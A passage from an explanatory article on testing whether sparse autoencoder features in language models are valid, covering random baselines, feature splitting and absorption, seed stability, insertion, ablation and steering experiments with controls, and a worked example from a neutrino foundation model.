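The size of the dictionary explains much of this. If the activations varied equally along 50 independent directions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.55 with the direction that separates the two classes. A researcher who searches the whole dictionary for the best feature will therefore find a fairly good one even if training contributed nothing. Testing on held-out data doesn't prevent this, because the chance alignment is between two directions and holds for new texts too.

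Readable descriptions aren't enough to validate a dictionary either. When feature directions were kept close to random, descriptions of the features predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for a trained SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can score well on such tests. However, the random model's features rarely recurred across seeds, so a reproducibility check could detect a problem that the description tests missed.

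A study might select 20 features from 16,384, predict clicks on held-out headlines with an AUC of 0.70, and present this as proof that the SAE has found meaningful concepts. The AUC is good evidence that the activations contain information about clicks. To support the claim about concepts, the researchers should repeat the selection, regression and test on a dictionary with a frozen encoder. If that dictionary reaches 0.69, the original result is almost no evidence for the learned features, whereas a score of only 0.60 would show that training made a difference. Randomly chosen features from a trained dictionary, as in Guo and colleagues' reading-time test, can't replace this baseline, because training shaped them too.

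The objection has less force against HypotheSAEs, because its final test uses annotators' marks instead of feature values.

### Features that miss cases

A feature can also be inactive on many texts that fit its description. One cause is feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries tend to divide general concepts into narrow ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a dictionary with features for dogs and cats but none for pets in general. A researcher running a regression on these features could then find that dogs predict clicks but miss the broader hypothesis about pets.

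The researchers found a real case in dictionaries trained on Google's Gemini embeddings. With 512 features, a feature for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of the "ab" examples, 88% of "ap" and 99% of "as". With 2,048 features, the closest equivalent was active on only 24%, 34% and 39%, and separate features covered the rest. With 131,072 features, the dictionary again had a general feature, active on 95%, 93% and 98%, alongside the specific ones. The gaps in the general feature's coverage also disappeared when the researchers let more features be active at once in the smaller dictionaries, so they may come from too strict a limit on active features.

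In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a mathematics feature that fails to activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. Training encourages this because using one feature in place of two leaves room for other features to activate.

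Absorption can hide an association completely. Suppose 100 of an exam's 1,000 questions are on mathematics, and 40 of those are on algebra. Students get 80% of the algebra questions wrong and 30% of all the others, so the error rate is 50% in mathematics and 30% in other subjects. But if the mathematics feature is inactive on algebra, the error rate is 30% where the feature is active and 32% where it isn't. Mathematics would look no harder than other subjects in the regression, even though the feature's description is correct for every question that activates it.

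### Measuring sensitivity

Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 activating texts, used GPT-4.1-mini to generate ten similar ones, and counted how many of the generated texts activated the feature. They didn't include a description of the feature in the prompt, so a bad description couldn't lower the score.

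They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Raters who didn't know each text's source judged 79% of the imitations that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of other real examples, so poor imitations don't explain most of the failures. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

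The figure of 82 is approximate because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.6 would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring 0.5 or lower. The researchers also excluded features that were rare or needed a longer context, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a feature covers everything in its description. The "living room" feature that fails in French could still have a perfect score, because the test texts imitate its examples, which would be in English. Finding such gaps requires independently labelled texts.

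### Stable predictions from unstable features

Predictions can be more stable than the features that produce them. In a simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every training run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. They found signs of the same pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different runs occupied similar subspaces.

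If the feature values in a second run were an invertible mixture of those in the first, z′ = Mz, the regression could make identical predictions from either, since

w · z = (M⁻ᵀw) · z′.

Real SAEs satisfy this only roughly, because each sets different values to zero. A lasso that keeps 20 features can also break the equivalence, since a concept that has its own feature in one run may be spread over several in another.

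Many individual features also appear to be stable. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Common features were the most likely to persist, so a finding about a frequent, general concept is probably safer than one about a rare one. In the health-record study, the features behind the main results changed with the seed, but the results seemed stable. The researchers didn't measure how much the predictions varied.

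A study can measure this variation by rerunning its whole pipeline:

1. Fix the training and held-out texts, then train the SAE from, say, five seeds.
2. Repeat the feature selection, regression and descriptions from the start for each seed.
3. Compare the held-out AUCs, and correlate the predictions for individual texts between runs.
4. Have the same annotator mark every description on the same held-out texts, and compare the marks between runs.

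The correlations matter because two runs can both have an AUC of 0.69 while giving high scores to different headlines. Comparing marks is better than comparing wording, since "expresses shock" and "mentions surprise" may apply to almost the same texts. Repeating the later steps several times with one dictionary also helps, because the lasso and the describing model add their own variation.

If the five runs make similar predictions but mark different concepts, the study can report that the outcome is predictable but shouldn't present one run's list as the explanation. A concept that appears in only one run may still be a real predictor if it passes the held-out test, but its absence from the other four suggests that any single list is incomplete. Testing 20 hypotheses in each of five runs makes 100 tests, so the Bonferroni cut-off falls from 0.0025 to 0.0005. Reporting only the seed with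 the best held-out score would mean using the held-out texts to select a run.

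## Intervention tests: whether the model uses the concept

A feature can predict a model's output without helping to produce it. Guo and colleagues, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example. Two numbers in a model's activations are always equal, and the rest of the model uses only one of them. The other predicts the output just as well, but changing it doesn't affect the output. Natural inputs can't show which one the model uses, because the two numbers never differ.

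A feature may also track a superficial cue that usually accompanies the concept, such as the word "therefore" in a reasoned argument. Researchers change the input to find out what activates a feature, and change the feature's value inside the model to find out what it does.

Before SAEs became common, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses the properties that probes detect in its activations. They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and measured how much BERT's word predictions worsened. How well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much removing it worsened the predictions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this and other limits of probing.

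### Inserting a few words

Several studies claim to have found "reasoning features", which are more active when a model works through a problem step by step than on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to the words that go with it. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the study compared 64-token passages of reasoning and general web text, and kept the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two.

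They then found the words that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into the web text. One version put three words at the start, scattered them through the passage or swapped them for random words. Others inserted short phrases, or added the words together with their usual preceding context. The measure of change was Cohen's d,

d = (mean activation with the words − mean activation without them) / pooled standard deviation.

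Across 22 configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features had a d of at least 0.2 (p < 0.05) under at least one version. This is a lenient standard, because 0.2 is a small effect and each feature had several chances to reach it. But in the 14 main configurations, an average of 44% of features reached 0.8, a large effect.

The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words. For each feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what activates it, wrote text without reasoning that might activate it, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated it most. A non-reasoning text was a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase was a counterexample if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early after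 finding three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features was a genuine reasoning feature by this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The insertion test shows that certain words are enough to activate a feature, but the feature may still track reasoning. Words like "therefore" are evidence of reasoning, so even a good detector might respond to them. The paraphrases are more informative because they keep the reasoning and change the words. Still, the fact that none of the 248 features passed is weaker evidence against them than it seems. A few counterexamples from many attempts can disqualify a feature, and Tian and colleagues found that even well-described features miss some texts they should cover. Running the same search on features for simple concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how often it rejects a sound feature.

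Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might favour cues. In their simplified model, every reasoning text contains the same cue, represented by one direction, while variation in wording and argument is spread over many other directions. Suppose the cue has a coefficient of 1, the variation has an average squared length of 1, and the sparsity penalty, like the lasso's, shrinks each coefficient by 0.1, stopping at zero. The cue's coefficient falls to 0.9. If the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, its typical coefficient is 0.1 before shrinkage, and about 15% of its squared length survives, compared with about 0.04% if it is spread over 900.

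This explains how a cue could displace the rest of the signal, but the explanation rests on the assumption that reasoning texts share only the cue. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself that was as strong as the cue, the SAE would preserve both equally well.

### The same test for clicks and deaths

The insertion test would also work for the surprise feature that predicts clicks. A researcher could compare "Carmaker recalls 10,000 brake pads" with "Carmaker recalls 10,000 shock absorbers". If the feature is active only on the headline about shock absorbers, it responds at least partly to the word "shock". For the reverse test, the researcher would rewrite "She opened the box and gasped" as "She opened the box and couldn't speak" and check whether the feature stays active. Neither test requires click data, since the researcher only has to embed the new headlines.

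A feature that failed both tests could still predict clicks, but the finding would be about a word rather than surprise. The researcher could then have annotators label the original headlines separately for the word and for surprise, and include both labels in the regression.

In Sainsbury and colleagues' hospital records, one feature responds to high troponin. A researcher using it to predict deaths might describe it as "heart damage". To test that description, the researcher could insert a normal troponin result into the records of patients who never had the test. If the feature becomes active, it may be tracking the doctor's decision to order the test. Inserting a routine sodium result instead would show whether any extra event has the same effect. The researcher could also delete the troponin results of patients with heart damage and see whether other signs of the condition keep the feature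 active. A feature that tracks the decision to test might predict deaths well in one hospital and poorly in another that tests everyone.

### Ablation and steering

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can remove the feature's contribution from the activations and run the remaining layers. This is called ablation. For a set S of features,

x′ = x − Σⱼ zⱼvⱼ, summing over the features j in S,

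where zⱼ is the feature's value and vⱼ is its decoder direction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) prefers ablation to steering because it has no strength to tune. However, ablation has no effect on inputs where the feature is inactive. It can also miss features that the model does use. If the model needs only one of two features that carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing.

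Steering works on any input, but it can push activations far outside their normal range. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) describes a feature that is strongly active on the word "primary". Steering with it doesn't meaningfully change the model's writing, and at high strength the model repeats "school". The paper distinguishes input features like this one, which detect a concept, from output features, which influence what the model writes.

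If steering a feature fails, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that few features change the output in one consistent direction, but the others can still affect it. Successful steering shows that a feature can influence the output, as with Gemma's stock forecasts, but the model may not normally rely on that feature for the task.

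### Controls for interventions

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will affect its output, so an intervention needs a control. Ma and colleagues steered a model with three supposed reasoning features at twice their maximum activation. Steering with one of them lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Steering with a random direction of the same size would have shown whether the drop was specific to the feature. The researchers treat this experiment as a minor supplement to their other tests.

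In September 2026, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues) ran a better-controlled test. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. A linear probe on layer 20 could still distinguish true statements from false ones, with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and separately by gradient, meaning how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The table shows how many answers changed when the researchers removed 16 features.

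| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by both alignment with the probe and activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed only half as many answers as removing those high in both rankings, even though the aligned features made up more of the activation's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%). The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the difference. The model also kept answering "True" or "False" every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does depend on this direction, but alignment alone was a poor guide to which features affect its answers.

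The random features are a weaker control than they seem, because most features are inactive on any given token. If about 100 of the 16,384 are active where the edit takes place, a random set of 16 has only about a 9% chance of including one of them. Removing inactive features changes nothing, so removing almost any set of active features would have a larger effect. One remedy is to choose random features that are active as often as the ones under study. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) instead adds random features until their combined contribution is about as large as that of the target features.

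Two other details weaken Tiwari and colleagues' result. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Also, the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so most changed answers were likely to go from "True" to "False". The fact that 86 of 90 did so is therefore weaker evidence of specific control than Tiwari and colleagues take it to be.

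Comparing a feature with random directions of matched size can also be too weak a test. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering strongly against selected features damaged unrelated tasks and made the text repetitive, while steering along random directions of about the same size did not. If a feature has a larger effect than a random direction, the model is sensitive to that feature, but the effect may have little to do with the feature's description. Researchers should therefore also measure the effect on tasks that the concept shouldn't influence.

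Researchers also need to keep the SAE's reconstruction error out of the comparison, as the later versions of the warfarin test did.

### Features that predict one concept but change several

A feature that predicts only one concept might seem a safe choice for changing that concept alone. In December 2025, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with artificial sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One of their measures, disentanglement, describes how far a feature's predictive value is concentrated on one concept:

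D = 1 + Σⱼ Rⱼ log Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is concept j's share of the feature's importance as a predictor. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, D is 1 if the feature is informative about only one concept and 0 if it is equally informative about all four. A feature with 90% of its importance on sentiment and 10% on tense would have a D of 0.77.

The SAE features had high disentanglement, though each concept was usually spread over about ten features. The researchers then took the feature most correlated with each value of a concept, such as past tense or positive sentiment, and set it to five times its maximum. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure the resulting changes, and defined

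selectivity = |change in the target's log-odds| / Σ |change in log-odds of each value of the other concepts|.

The four concepts have 11 values in total, so a feature that changed everything equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE, the model and how strongly the concepts were correlated in training. Steering therefore affected the target more than a typical other value, but the combined side effects were usually larger than the intended effect.

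Steering has side effects because each feature changes several concepts on its own, not because features interact. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. These side effects matter for experiments like Feldman and colleagues', where steering towards insults also changed the position a reply took on leaf blowers.

The test is limited because the probes that measured the changes show only what information is present in the final layer. Measuring tense and sentiment in generated text would show more directly whether the side effects reach the output.

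### Estimating an effect before intervening

Guo and colleagues measured how badly correlations predict intervention effects in four language models, on 11 tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 here. Removing the feature that ranked highest on a statistical measure of importance barely changed this probability, but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. (The researchers picked this example afterwards to illustrate the problem.)

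They recommend estimating the effect from the gradient of the model's output. If F is the output and Δ is the change to the activations, the estimate is the average of Δ · ∇F over the inputs. When ablating feature j at one token, Δ is −zⱼvⱼ, so

estimated effect = −zⱼ(vⱼ · ∇F).

Calculating ∇F takes a single backward pass per input. This formula probably also explains why the highest-gradient features had so little effect in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. That ranking ignored zⱼ, and removing a feature whose value is already near zero changes little, even if its gradient is large.

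Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it used only the final token. It therefore predicted zero effect for features that were active only on earlier tokens, and those predictions counted as wrong.

The probe and the gradient can disagree for three reasons. The output may respond nonlinearly to the feature, which a straight line fitted across different inputs doesn't capture. Other activations may vary with the feature in natural text but stay fixed during the intervention, as in the example of the two equal numbers. In an ablation, the size of the edit may also be related to how sensitive the model is on that input. Gradient estimates were accurate for small changes, but at five times a feature's maximum activation, the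 actual effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size.

The model doesn't compute clicks or deaths, so they have no such gradient. The nearest equivalent would be to prompt a language model to predict which of two headlines will get more clicks, then ablate a surprise feature and see whether the prediction changes.

### A worked procedure from neutrino physics

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, August 2026) combines most of these safeguards. The study uses PolarBERT, a model trained on simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino detector made of light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. PolarBERT reads the pulses of light from each event and summarises them in 256 numbers, which a final component, the direction head, uses to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers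 trained an SAE with 1,024 features on these summaries.

They split a million events into a separate group for each stage, with 75% for training the SAE, 10% for checking its reconstructions, 7% for finding candidate features, 6% for confirming them and 2% for interventions. They fixed the rules for each stage before looking at its results. Two of their concepts were a clean event, with few auxiliary pulses (weakly confirmed signals that are more likely to be noise), and an event dominated by such pulses. The table shows results for the leading candidate features for these two concepts.

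| Stage | Test | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Rank features by how well they identify the concept | 13 |
| Matched controls | Compare events with similar brightness, pulse counts and direction | 3 |
| Confirmation | Repeat the measurements on new events | 3 |
| Intervention on the direction head | Remove the feature and compare with similar features | 0 |

Primary candidates needed an AUC of at least 0.75 and had to pass the matched comparisons. Two features met both criteria, one for bright, clean events (AUC 0.91) and one for auxiliary activity (0.83). The researchers kept a third feature, for clean events, as a secondary finding because it passed the controls but had an AUC of only 0.70. The other ten candidates were too weak, too rarely active or too close to chance after matching.

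The AUCs of the three features hardly changed on new events. The discovery group had about 70,000 events, so chance had little influence on the rankings. Matched controls removed a more serious source of error. Matching reduced the bright-clean feature's AUC on the new events to 0.79, so part of its association came from properties such as brightness. The researchers also added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, which raised the auxiliary feature's activation and lowered the bright-clean feature's, as their descriptions imply.

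For the interventions, the researchers compared each feature with 20 others that were active about as often. Removing the bright-clean feature increased the error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, against 0.024 degrees for the comparison features. Replacing the whole summary with its average shifted the estimated direction by 56 degrees, so the direction head does depend on the summary. To check whether related features were compensating for the missing one, they removed a family of 194 clean-event features together. This also had no effect in three of the four dictionaries, but in the fourth it changed the error by about 10 degrees because the family included a feature that was essential for reconstruction. Copying values from clean events into auxiliary ones had no effect either.

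A null result is more convincing if the same method can detect an effect elsewhere. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second component, the uncertainty head, to predict the direction head's error from the same unchanged summaries. Removing the bright-clean feature raised the predicted error by about 36%, far more than removing the comparison features did, and the effect appeared in all four dictionaries. The auxiliary feature passed the test only in the main dictionary. The researchers report the secondary feature's effect on the uncertainty head only in combination with the bright-clean feature.

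Whether the model uses a feature depends on the computation that follows it. The bright-clean feature is irrelevant to one component and important to another, even though its values are the same for both.

### Measurement without use

The bright-clean feature would be a sound measure of event quality even if no component of the model used it. Its validity depends on how well it separates clean events from others after matching, and an intervention on the model can't change that. Similarly, a feature of a hospital record can predict deaths among new patients even if the model doesn't use it when generating the rest of the record.

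Information that the model doesn't use can still be valuable. The direction head's median error was 51.3 degrees across all simulated events. Keeping only the brightest 20% reduced it to 20.2 degrees, while keeping the 20% with the lowest predicted error reduced it to 3.2 degrees. The SAE helped identify some of the information these predictions rely on, but it wasn't responsible for the improvement, since a linear regression on the original 256 numbers did equally well.

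Information that a model doesn't use may be more easily lost when the model changes. A linear probe on PolarBERT's summaries explained 99.7% of the variance in an event's total charge, a measure of brightness, before the model was trained to estimate direction, and 96.0% afterwards. The loss is small, but nothing in that training preserves information that isn't needed to estimate direction. Anyone using a feature to measure something should therefore check it again after the model is updated.

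Conversely, a feature can be essential to the model but useless as a predictor. Removing another PolarBERT feature increased the direction error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events and 11 degrees on dim ones. Raising it above its normal value also made the estimates worse. The feature's average activation rises with brightness, but it separates individual bright and dim events with an AUC of only 0.53. A feature with the same value on every input can't correlate with any outcome, yet removing it could ruin the model's output.
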